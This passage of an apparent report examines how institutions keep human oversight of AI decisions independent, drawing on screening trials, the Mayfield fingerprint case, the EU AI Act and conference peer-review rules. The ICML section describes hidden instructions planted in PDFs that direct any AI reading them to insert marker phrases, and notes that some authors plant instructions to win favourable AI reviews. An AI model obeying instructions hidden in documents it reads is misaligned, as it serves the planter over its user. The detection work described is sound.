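The procedure might still help later by keeping people in practice, but one experiment found no such benefit. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised checking health claims, some seeing the AI's answer first and others the evidence first. About eight days later, those who returned judged new claims without AI answers. The evidence-first group did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. The AI's answers during practice were always correct and the groups differed in more than the order, so the experiment is weak evidence about daily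 work with an AI that makes mistakes.

### Using the log to tell good revisions from bad

Even if judging first does not improve the average decision, an institution can use the log to check whether its overseers use the AI well. Suppose an overseer and an AI judge the same 1,000 yes/no cases. The overseer is right in 80% of them and the AI in 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 720 cases, only the AI in 180, only the overseer in 80, and neither in 20. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so they disagree on 260 cases.

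An overseer who follows the AI in 70% of these disagreements, regardless of which is right, gets 720 + 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 80 = 870 correct verdicts, or 87.0%. That is better than working alone but worse than the AI. An overseer who follows the AI in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong gets 720 + 0.8 × 180 + 0.6 × 80 = 912 correct verdicts, or 91.2%, which is better than the AI.

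| | Switches regardless | Switches selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Switches where the AI is right | 126 of 180 | 144 of 180 |
| Switches where the AI is wrong | 56 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| All switches | 182 of 260 | 176 of 260 |
| Correct final verdicts | 870 | 912 |

The two overseers switch almost equally often, so a manager who only counts how often people follow the AI can't tell them apart. The manager has to compare how often each overseer switches when the AI is right and when it is wrong. This requires the first verdict, because without it a final verdict that matches the AI's could be either a switch or an agreement from the start. It also requires the true answer in a random sample of disagreements. In this example, 200 cases would supply about 50 disagreements, which would give the manager roughly an 80% chance of detecting the second overseer's selectivity at the usual 5% significance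 level.

The institution can use the same figures to decide whether to let the overseer settle disagreements with the AI. An overseer who switches to the AI's answer in 80% of the 180 disagreements where the AI is right still gets 36 of them wrong. To do better than the AI alone, they must keep more than 36 of their own 80 correct verdicts, which means switching in fewer than 55% of the disagreements where the AI is wrong. If they can't, the institution should have someone else settle the disagreements, or accept the AI's answer.

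*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams working with AI, also recorded each team's answer before revealing the AI's suggestions. It argues that comparing a team's answers before and after isolates the AI's effect. That is nearly right, but people sometimes change their minds just from looking at a question again. An institution could measure how often this happens by withholding the AI's answer in a random tenth of cases and still asking for a second look.

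### How the procedure fails

Some overseers will give token first answers, since a real judgment takes effort and the AI can answer in seconds. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 clinicians who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the instructions. Some pasted in the case without their own answer.

The institution can use the log to detect guessing. An overseer who tosses a coin in the 1,000 cases above will disagree with the AI on about 500, and the AI will be wrong in about 50 of those. That 10% matches the AI's overall error rate, whereas the AI was wrong in 31% of its disagreements with the real reviewer. A person who types "approve" every time is harder to detect if nearly all cases are sound, so the institution should plant some errors. It can also give the first verdict consequences, for instance by referring every disagreement to a senior colleague. These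 measures don't prove that the person reached the first verdict without another AI, so the institution needs separate checks for that.

Other overseers rarely change their first judgment. The radiologists who judged first changed 70 of 10,560 findings, and revised about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the tool. If the overseer in the example switched in 5% of disagreements, regardless of which side was right, they would be correct in 80.5% of cases, hardly better than working alone. The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the tool hadn't flagged (6% of the time, compared with 11% among those who saw the flags from the start).

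Everett and colleagues' clinicians were more willing to change their answers than the radiologists were. Their average score rose from 75% on their first answers to 82% on their final ones. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI explained where it disagreed with them and why, while the radiologists' tool gave only a flag and a confidence score, which may account for the difference. An institution could therefore show the AI's reasons after the first answer is locked. But reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, so an institution that shows them should monitor both switching rates.

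Locking an officer's verdict before she sees the AI's answer does not make it unassisted if AI has already shaped the file. If her cases arrive in a queue that an AI has labelled "high risk", she knows its answer before she opens the first document. An AI summary can also steer her, or a judge who reads one before a hearing. The institution should remove such labels, mix in some cases that the AI did not flag, and give the officer the original documents. If a file is too long to read without an AI summary, the institution should record that in the log and not count the verdict as unassisted.

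The AI's answers in earlier cases can also influence the verdict a person records before seeing its answer to the current one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe their previous study, in which people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI and kept making its errors after they stopped using it. In their new experiments, a warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the effect, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

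An officer who has seen a tool's answers every day for a year may therefore repeat the tool's mistakes in a first verdict. The institution can test for this by giving old cases to experienced users of the tool and to newcomers. The experienced users should do better overall. If they do worse than newcomers on the cases the tool got wrong, they have probably learned its errors, and their first verdicts are a weaker check on the tool than they appear.

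## Running a second review without AI

A judgment-first procedure still relies on one person. An unassisted second review adds a second reviewer, which roughly doubles the reviewing work, so most institutions will reserve it for the decisions they have selected for full or sampled review.

### The steps and the reasons for them

Suppose a benefits officer, working with an AI, has decided that a claimant committed fraud. The second review then has six steps:

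1. A manager chooses a reviewer who does not answer to the officer. People hesitate to contradict someone who influences their pay or promotion.
2. The reviewer gets the original bank statements and letters instead of an AI summary. If the summary omits a letter, everyone who relies on it will miss the letter.
3. The software hides the officer's verdict and everything the AI produced, including risk labels and highlighted passages.
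4. The reviewer records a verdict with reasons, and the software compares it with the officer's. The two don't discuss the case before this, because the more confident one might persuade the other.
5. An arbiter settles any disagreement.
6. The agency later records who proved right.

Sending a case for review can reveal the first verdict. If the agency sends only fraud findings to second reviewers, they will know what the officer decided, so the agency should also send some cases where the officer found no fraud.

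Finally, the agency should follow up disputed cases and a random sample of the cases on which both people agreed. Without that sample, it won't learn how often both were wrong, and the second review is meant to reduce those shared errors.

### What the arbiter may see

An arbiter who sees only the original evidence gives a third independent opinion, and the majority decides. This works well if the evidence is short enough for everyone to take in fully, but badly if the decisive fact is hard to find. For example, the reviewer may have noticed on page 212 that the suspicious payments came from the claimant's sister. If the arbiter misses that page, as the officer did, the two of them will wrongly outvote the reviewer.

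An arbiter who reads both complete files will see the evidence each reviewer relied on, but also which verdict came from a senior colleague and which one the AI supported. A reasonable compromise is for the arbiter to record a provisional view from the evidence, then read both sets of reasons, with names removed and in the same format, before deciding. If the AI drew a reviewer's attention to a payment, the reviewer can cite the payment, which the arbiter can check, but not the AI's opinion of it. The case for having the arbiter look at the evidence first rests on experiments on anchoring, not on any trial of arbitration.

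### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening is the best place to study second reviews because it has used them for decades and has tested AI in large trials. In double reading, two radiologists each examine the same mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a third expert or a panel settles disagreements. About 2.1 million women a year attend screening in the UK (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*), so double reading requires more than four million readings a year. Fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer.

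European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain it because they lack experienced breast radiologists. Even with two readers, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to data cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

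Whether a second reading is worthwhile can depend on the arbiter who settles disagreements. Suppose two radiologists each read the scans of 10,000 women, 64 of whom have cancer. Each radiologist catches 75% of the cancers and wrongly flags 4% of the healthy women, and their errors are unrelated. Both flag 36 of the cancers, only one of them flags another 24, and both miss four. They also disagree about 763 healthy women, so the arbiter has to find 24 cancers among 787 disputed cases, or about 3%.

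If an arbiter gets used to dismissing disputed cases and ends up dismissing them all, the programme detects only 36 cancers, compared with the 48 that one radiologist would have found alone. If the arbiter instead recalls every woman in a disputed case for more tests, the programme detects 60 cancers but also recalls 763 healthy women.

### How radiologists respond to wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that shows why the second reader should not see the AI's output. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

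The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong. A second reader who sees the same suggestion is therefore a poor safeguard. If two readers are each wrong on 80% of the images with wrong suggestions, both must be wrong on at least 60% of them, even if they never confer.

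The experiment was small. It also cannot show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong. All the radiologists saw the AI's suggestions, so it is unclear how well they would have rated the same images without them.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial measured the overall effect of using AI in real mammography screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading without AI or to AI-supported reading, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial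 intelligence model*). Most women in this group therefore had only one human reader, assisted by AI.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

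The AI group also needed 44.2% fewer readings, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are the main evidence of what the readers missed, although some only became visible later. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading met that standard. The lower rate could be due to chance, but the increase in the share of cancers caught probably isn't (p = 0.031).

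This is strong evidence against a general rule of unassisted second review, because a screening programme that required two unassisted readers would do far more work and probably catch fewer cancers. For 100,000 women, double reading takes 200,000 readings, while the AI-supported method would take about 112,000 and find about 140 more cancers at screening. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, but the interval cancer figures show no sign that more cancers were missed in the AI group.

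### What the trials leave untested

MASAI had no group in which one radiologist read with AI and another without it. The trial therefore can't show whether an unassisted second reader would have caught some of the roughly 80 interval cancers in the AI group.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, provides some evidence that independent readings are useful but that one of the readers can be a machine. Its radiologists didn't see the AI's results when they read the images, and any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a panel discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, if not more, and two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone.

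AI and people also seem to have trouble with the same cancers. *Performance across different versions* tested the software on old mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had caught, but to only 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those missed cancers would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave its top score to 94% of the cancers that screening had caught, but still to only 45% of the interval cancers, so the upgrade helped mainly with cancers that people were already finding.

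Mammography also suits AI better than most oversight does. Radiologists answer the same narrow question for millions of women, and screening programmes learn about many of their misses within a few years. An institution that approves a few unusual projects a year has no comparable record, so MASAI is weak evidence on whether such an institution can do without a second person. The trial enrolled women for only 20 months, which is too short to show how well radiologists will read if they have always had AI.

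A larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and has no results yet. It plans to include about 660,000 women at some 30 centres. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups, to which the researchers assign whole clinic days at random:

- two experts read each mammogram without AI;
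- one expert reads it, and the AI then acts as the second reader;
- the AI reads it before anyone else, and one or two experts then read it knowing the AI's result.

People settle disagreements in all three groups. In the last one, a very high AI score always sends the case to arbitration.

In the group where the AI reads after the expert, the expert judges every image unassisted. The researchers plan to compare each AI group with double reading, but not the two AI groups with each other, so EDITH may not show whether it is better to hide the AI's result from the expert. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, and counting interval cancers takes about three more years, so the full results on missed cancers are unlikely before late 2031.

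Women can opt out of AI involvement in the EDITH trial, and two experts then read their images without it (University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026)). A programme can therefore offer unassisted review to people who want it without requiring it for everyone. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

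### The Mayfield error and blind verification

Forensic science provides a clear example of a second review that failed. In 2004, three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all concluded that a fingerprint from the Madrid bombings was Brandon Mayfield's. He spent two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew its identification after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

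The second and third FBI examiners both knew that a colleague had already made the match. The third, a unit chief, later admitted that his respect for the other two had biased him. A panel of outside experts called both of their examinations "tainted". But the Department of Justice's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* found too little evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. The second examiner had left no notes and refused an interview, and the court's expert had made the same mistake without any pressure to agree with FBI colleagues.

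The court's expert also knew the FBI's answer, so his agreement with it is weaker evidence than it seems. By his own account, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" once he had found eight matching features.

Hiding the first verdict might not have prevented the error. Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints had up to ten features in a similar arrangement, which could also have misled a blind verifier. The FBI's computer search made such a coincidence more likely because it searches millions of people's prints for those most like the one from the crime scene. One expert told the inspector general's staff that he had encountered 25 to 30 false identifications while serving on a certification board, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. Any AI that searches for the best match creates the same risk, because it gives every reviewer the candidate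 they are most likely to mistake for a true match.

The unit chief also said that in about three years he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the examiners were very careful because they expected a check, or the verifiers missed their errors. An institution with such a record should plant some errors to find out which explanation is right.

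By 2011, the FBI had introduced blind verification for cases in which the conclusion depended on a single print. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes the procedure. A supervisor chose a verifier from a different team and supplied an unmarked photograph, because a screen image would have revealed that the computer had suggested a match. Verifiers also received some prints for which the first examiner had found no match, so they couldn't assume there was one. The FBI had considered making decoy cases but found that this took too long. Ordinary verification, in which the verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion, continued alongside blind verification.

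When two FBI examiners disagree, they exchange notes and discuss the case. If they can't settle it, their superiors decide. The inspector general had recommended bringing in new examiners instead, fearing that one examiner would talk the other into agreeing. The FBI kept the discussion but agreed to document every dispute, and it has another examiner blind-verify any resulting identification.

It is hard to tell how much blind verification improved accuracy. The FBI used it to recheck 174 earlier identifications, each based on a single print and a computer search, and confirmed all of them. This is reassuring, but even if the true error rate were about 1.7%, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The reviewers may also have been prone to the same mistakes as the original examiners. Examiners reported that they now felt free to disagree and sometimes did, which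 had been extremely unusual before. That suggests the reviews had become more independent, though not necessarily more accurate.

### What the EU requires for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second human check, but only for remote biometric identification. In this process, AI identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. According to Bluenote Logic's copy of the text, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

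The European Commission's examples show how narrow the scope is. A system that compares a face from CCTV footage with an indexed collection of internet pictures is covered. A camera that visitors have to step in front of to enter a stadium is not covered, and neither is software that only verifies that people are who they claim to be.

The requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law classes the requirement as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

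Article 14(5) does not forbid either person from using AI. Both may see the system's match and its confidence score, and either could run the images through another face-recognition tool. "Separately" implies that each person must make their own check, but the article does not require their answers to be hidden from each other. A recital, which guides interpretation of the Act, says that one of the two may be the system's operator and that having the system log their checks automatically could be enough. Two employees who each look at the same 97% score and click "confirm" might therefore comply.

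An organisation that wants independent checks has to go further. It could give each reviewer the camera image and six similar faces, without scores, and ask which one matches, if any. Some of these tests should contain no match, so that reviewers can't assume there is one.

The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed it to 2 December 2027.

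### How second reviews fail

Two reviewers who learned the job with the same AI can make the same mistakes, even if they review a case without it and never discuss the case with each other. The institution can test for this using old cases, as it can with a single overseer. If both reviewers do much worse on cases the AI got wrong than on equally difficult ones it got right, the institution should replace one of them with someone who trained without AI or on a different tool. People who trained without AI will become harder to find as older staff retire.

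Reviewers may also take less care because they expect each other to catch mistakes. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of mistakes. If two reviewers relax and each miss 30%, and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 9%, which is barely better than one careful reviewer. If each misses 32%, the pair does worse. An institution that samples cases for second review should not tell the first reviewer which ones it will choose. Where every case gets a second review, it can plant mistakes and score each reviewer's verdicts separately, so that the pair's combined result doesn't conceal one reviewer's carelessness.

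An arbiter who knows that the AI supports the first reviewer may see two opinions against one and side with that reviewer. But a reviewer who simply accepted the AI's answer adds no independent opinion. If the arbiter always rules this way, the first verdict always stands and the second review is pointless. An institution can check its records for this bias. For example, if an arbiter backed the AI-supported verdict in 90 of 100 disputes, but that verdict proved right in only 60 of the 100, the arbiter rejected at least 30 correct objections.

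An institution can also test the AI's influence directly. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists double-read mammograms and discussed them without AI, then did so again with AI at least six weeks later. Arbiters could similarly judge the same old disputes twice, seeing the AI's answer only once. It would be better for a random half to see it in the first round and the rest in the second, because otherwise any change might come from practice or from remembering the cases. If their rulings move towards the AI's answer even where it was wrong, the institution should keep that answer out of arbitration.

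## Checking that people worked without AI

A reviewer's verdict and reasons look much the same whether she worked alone or consulted a chatbot on her phone. An institution that asks for an unassisted review has seven main ways to check whether the reviewer used AI, listed here roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | The person knew the rule and accepted it | Whether they kept it |
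| Disclosure rule | How honest people use AI | What other people leave out |
| Logs on managed devices | Which AI tools ran on that device, and when | What the person did on a private phone |
| Oral questioning | Whether the person understands their own reasons | Where the reasons came from |
| Hidden markers in documents | AI text based on the document ended up in the review | Any use that leaves no AI text behind |
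| Statistical comparison with AI output | The wording or the errors resemble an AI's | Who did the thinking |
| Supervised room without devices | Nobody consulted AI during the session | What AI told them beforehand |

### Declarations, disclosure, logs and questions

A signed declaration costs almost nothing and stops people from claiming they didn't know the rule, but it is weak evidence that they followed it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with 48,340 respondents in which about half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and more than half admitted hiding it. Some people also forget what they signed. In the paper's survey of reviewers at a machine-learning conference, nearly 10% were unsure which of two AI rules had applied to them two months earlier.

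A disclosure rule asks people to report which AI tools they used and for what. It suits an institution that allows some uses, but works only if people can admit to using AI without suffering for it. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. NeurIPS, a third, asked authors who submitted to its 2026 opinion-paper track to state how they had used AI. So many papers seemed to break the track's rules that its chairs decided they couldn't rely on these statements.

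Logs are harder to falsify, but they cover only the devices and accounts that the institution controls. Among the reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey who specified what kind of AI subscription they had used, only about one in six named a licence from an employer or university. Some respondents proposed that the conference provide a logged AI tool. Its logs would show how people use that tool, but someone who wanted to hide how they used AI would use a different one.

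In oral questioning, a colleague asks the overseer to explain the verdict without notes. This exposes people who pasted in an answer they never read, but not those who read the AI's answer closely and came to agree with it. Among the reviewers who had used AI, 83% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews, so most of them would probably have passed. Someone who worked without AI might still fail because they were nervous.

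### The ICML 2026 markers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has made one of the largest attempts to enforce a no-AI rule. In 2026 it had 24,661 papers and 17,886 reviewers. In 2025 it had banned reviewers from using AI at all. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some senior researchers thought such bans unrealistic, while others feared that reviewers were handing their judgment to AI.

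The organisers therefore offered two rules. The conservative rule banned AI throughout the review. The permissive rule let reviewers use it to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the conservative rule, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. No reviewer who asked for the permissive rule had to follow the conservative one, so everyone under the ban had agreed to it.

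*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes how the conference checked whether reviewers had used AI. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. To each PDF they added an instruction, which an AI could read but a human reader could not see, to include both phrases in any review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to an AI and pasted the AI's review into the form, that review would probably contain both phrases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

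The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. A person inspected each one to rule out reviewers who had noticed the instruction and were merely mentioning it. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires one author of each paper to be nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 held that role. The conference rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated.

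The random choice of phrases protects honest reviewers whatever their style. If an honest review happens to contain seven of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among the seven is (7/170,000)², or about one in 590 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative rule, the chance of at least one false match is then about 0.00009, close to the organisers' own figure of 0.0001 (one in 10,000). Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the marker method, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a test based on writing style offers no such protection. A reviewer who naturally writes like an AI would fail it repeatedly.

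### How much the markers missed

The organisers acknowledged that people could easily evade the markers, especially since the method was public for almost the whole review period. They wrote that the method might catch only some of the "most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer gives the AI the paper and copies its answer.

The survey suggests that the markers missed most of the reviewers who broke the ban on AI. Of 732 reviewers who said they were under the conservative rule, which banned AI, 165 (22.5%) admitted using it. The survey excluded people the conference had already caught, so these were additional cases. If the same share of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban broke it, the markers caught fewer than one in five of those who did. The estimate is rough because only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, and they may not be typical.

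Under the permissive rule, more than 90% of reviewers said they had used AI, but the same check flagged only about 2.9% of their reviews, compared with 1.5% under the ban. The most common use in the survey was polishing text the reviewer had written, which doesn't require giving the AI the paper.

The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer followed the rule. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviewers break the rule, half of them in a way the marker can detect, and the marker works 80% of the time. It catches 40 people, which leaves 60 rule-breakers among the 960 reviewers without a flag. The chance that a given reviewer broke the rule falls only from 10% before the check to about 6% for those without a flag. If only a tenth of the breaches were detectable, the marker would catch eight people and the chance would fall to about 9%.

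### Objections to hidden markers

The best-known objections concern NeurIPS, which later in 2026 hid similar instructions in its papers to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He had at first rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to win a favourable AI review, as some authors do. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, calls the prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched and puts too much blame on reviewers. In Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, an unnamed critic predicted that ICML's sanctions would only demotivate reviewers.

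Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, who helped develop the method, defends hidden prompts as "viable and feasible". He says researchers gave ICML's approach "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text without making any effort.

Consent partly answers Auer's objection, though popularity doesn't. ICML's reviewers had agreed to the ban, and the organisers had said they planned to use automated detection tools. An institution can go a little further by announcing that it may mark documents, without saying how, and by naming someone to contact about a strange instruction. It should also choose rare phrases, because an honest reviewer might easily write something like "The claims of the paper", which The Transmitter gives as an example from NeurIPS.

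### AI-text detectors and false accusations

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a passage. The institution doesn't have to prepare the document in advance, and the detector can catch AI text even if the reviewer never uploaded the document to an AI. But it can also flag text that people wrote themselves. The share of flags that are correct depends on how many people break the rule.

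Suppose a detector catches 70% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of honest reviewers. Among 1,000 reviewers, it would produce these results:

| | 10% break the rule | 1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers it flags | 70 of 100 | 7 of 10 |
| Honest reviewers it flags | 9 of 900 | About 10 of 990 |
| Accusations that are right | 89% | 41% |

The institution can estimate how many reviewers broke the rule from the share of reviews that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 70% of rule-breakers' reviews and 1% of other reviews. If f is the share of reviews flagged and p is the share of reviewers who broke the rule, then f = 0.70p + 0.01(1 − p), which gives p = (f − 0.01)/0.69. If the detector flags 7.9% of reviews, about 10% of reviewers broke the rule. The institution can therefore check whether a rule is working even with a detector too unreliable to prove that any one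 person broke it, provided it has measured both error rates on text like its own.

Some detectors do much better than the one in the example. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found that one, Pangram, almost never flagged human text or missed AI text. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, if 1% of people broke the rule and the detector caught them all, a third of the people it flagged would have followed the rule.

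Results can also change with the amount of text examined. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram rated a passage of about 300 words from one of his essays as entirely AI-written, but rated the whole essay as entirely human. He says he wrote all of it himself. At NeurIPS, 28.2% of the opinion papers got Pangram's maximum score at its default settings, but 2.2% did when the chairs had it examine pieces of about 100 words.

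The NeurIPS chairs nevertheless used Pangram for sanctions, with the shorter pieces and cautious thresholds. They rejected 178 papers and, for another 123, asked for evidence such as a version history that included a draft from before the AI's edits. ICLR was more careful, although Pangram had rated 21% of its 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The organisers used detectors only to choose what senior reviewers should examine, and acted only on concrete evidence such as invented references. That protects honest people better, but a competent AI review contains no invented references, so this evidence will become rarer as models improve.

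A detector's usefulness also depends on how the rule is worded. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that detectors often classify a human review as AI-written if an AI has polished it. An institution that wants to rely on detectors must therefore ban polishing too, although about 40% of the reviewers in ICML's planning surveys said that losing AI's help with writing would hamper them. The paper argues that even a complete ban has a drawback, because detection mostly catches careless people, and determined ones learn from it to hide their use better.

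### Words and judgments

A rule requiring unassisted judgment is about who did the thinking, which AI-text detectors can't measure directly because they examine only the text. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, gives an example in which 40% of authors think and write for themselves, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. Even a perfect detector would flag the last two groups, so only two-thirds of the people it flagged would have left much of their thinking to AI.

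Jessica leaves out people who take their ideas from AI and write the text themselves, because she thinks they are much less common, but among overseers they may be the main problem. If an official asks a chatbot which of two witnesses to believe, gets a one-word answer, and then writes her reasons herself, no detector will find the AI's contribution in her text.

An institution can also check by comparing a reviewer's verdicts with the AI's. Suppose it plants 20 cases that the AI gets wrong, and honest reviewers make the same mistake in a quarter of them. If the cases are independent, an honest reviewer would repeat 15 or more of the AI's mistakes by chance only about once in 260,000 times. Repeating that many is strong evidence that the AI influenced the reviewer, but not that she broke the rule. She may have learned its errors from permitted use, as people did in Vicente and Matute's research.

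### How chess and the conclave enforce unaided thought

Competitive chess has dealt with this problem for longer than most institutions, because a chess program on a phone can now beat any human player. A player who has a phone at the board loses the game, and officials may search players' clothes and bags. Many tournaments also delay their broadcasts, often by 15 minutes, so an accomplice who is watching can't send advice in time.

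Officials also compare players' moves with a chess program's choices, allowing for each player's rating. They can't safely convict on this comparison alone, because a test that wrongly flags one honest performance in 10,000 will produce about ten false alarms a year if officials screen 100,000 performances. The statistics are more useful for deciding whom to watch. For example, the grandmaster Igors Rausis's results had already aroused suspicion when a photograph in 2019 showed him using a phone in a toilet during a tournament. The International Chess Federation banned him for six years.

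The papal conclave, in which cardinals elect a pope, relies on isolation and conscience. The cardinals swear an oath, give up their phones, and see no newspapers or television until they have chosen. Technicians search the Sistine Chapel for hidden devices. These precautions are meant to prevent leaks and outside pressure, but they also work against AI use. In May 2025, 133 cardinals elected Leo XIV under these conditions in two days.

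Competitive chess and the papal conclave restrict outside help only during the game or the vote. Leading players spend months preparing with chess programs and may play a memorised computer move at the board without breaking any rule. Cardinals can read and discuss whatever they like until the conclave begins. Nobody tries to establish where a player or a cardinal got an idea beforehand.

### Officials who work for months

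An institution could isolate regulators for the last stage of a dam assessment, though not for the full six months it takes. For example, five officials could work on the file with ordinary tools for six months, then spend two days in a supervised room with the original documents on paper and no devices. There they would discuss the case, vote and write down their reasons, each with a page reference. Across all five officials, the isolated stage would take ten working days out of about 650.

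The session shows that the officials could reach and defend a decision without asking an AI at that point, but AI summaries they read in March may still have influenced that decision. An institution that needs independence should include someone who has never seen the AI's material and have that person record a verdict before the discussion starts.

Like chess organizers who delay broadcasts, the institution could hold back a decisive part of the evidence, such as the final test results, until the session begins. If that evidence is available only inside the room, an official's accomplice, or the official on a break, can't easily consult an AI about it. This works only if two days are enough to understand the evidence.

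Of the methods used to catch cheating in chess, statistical screening carries over least well to oversight. A chess player makes dozens of moves in a game, and a program can evaluate each one, but a regulator who decides three cases a year makes too few decisions for a statistical comparison.

### Privacy, independence and disability

Logs kept to check whether a judge used AI may also include searches that show which way she is leaning before she has decided. A court administrator who can read them could put pressure on her or leak them. A court that keeps logs should put other judges in control of them, record which tools ran but not what the judge typed, and open the records only after a specific complaint. These limits make breaches harder to detect, but that is a reasonable trade-off for keeping the executive out of a judge's deliberations.

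Searches and device bans can exclude people with disabilities. Some people need dictation software, a screen reader or a hearing aid that connects to a phone, and some people with diabetes monitor their blood sugar through an app. The institution can inspect these devices or provide its own, with the AI functions switched off. It should arrange this privately before the session, so that nobody has to explain a medical condition at the door.

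Ordinary software also causes false alarms. For example, a log could record an unrequested AI answer on a search page as use of AI. ICML's conservative rule exempted inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spell-checkers. This kind of exemption is fair, but it gives rule-breakers an excuse that is hard to disprove, so a log entry alone should lead to a question rather than a penalty.

No search can find what people have already learned from AI, and asking them helps little, as with the judges in the Quebec pilot.

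### How severe the penalty should be

Suppose an official can save eight hours of work, worth $400, by secretly using AI. If she considers only the money, a penalty deters her when its cost times the chance of detection exceeds $400. The penalty must therefore exceed $1,000 if the chance of detection is 40%, $8,000 if it is 5%, and $40,000 if it is 1%.

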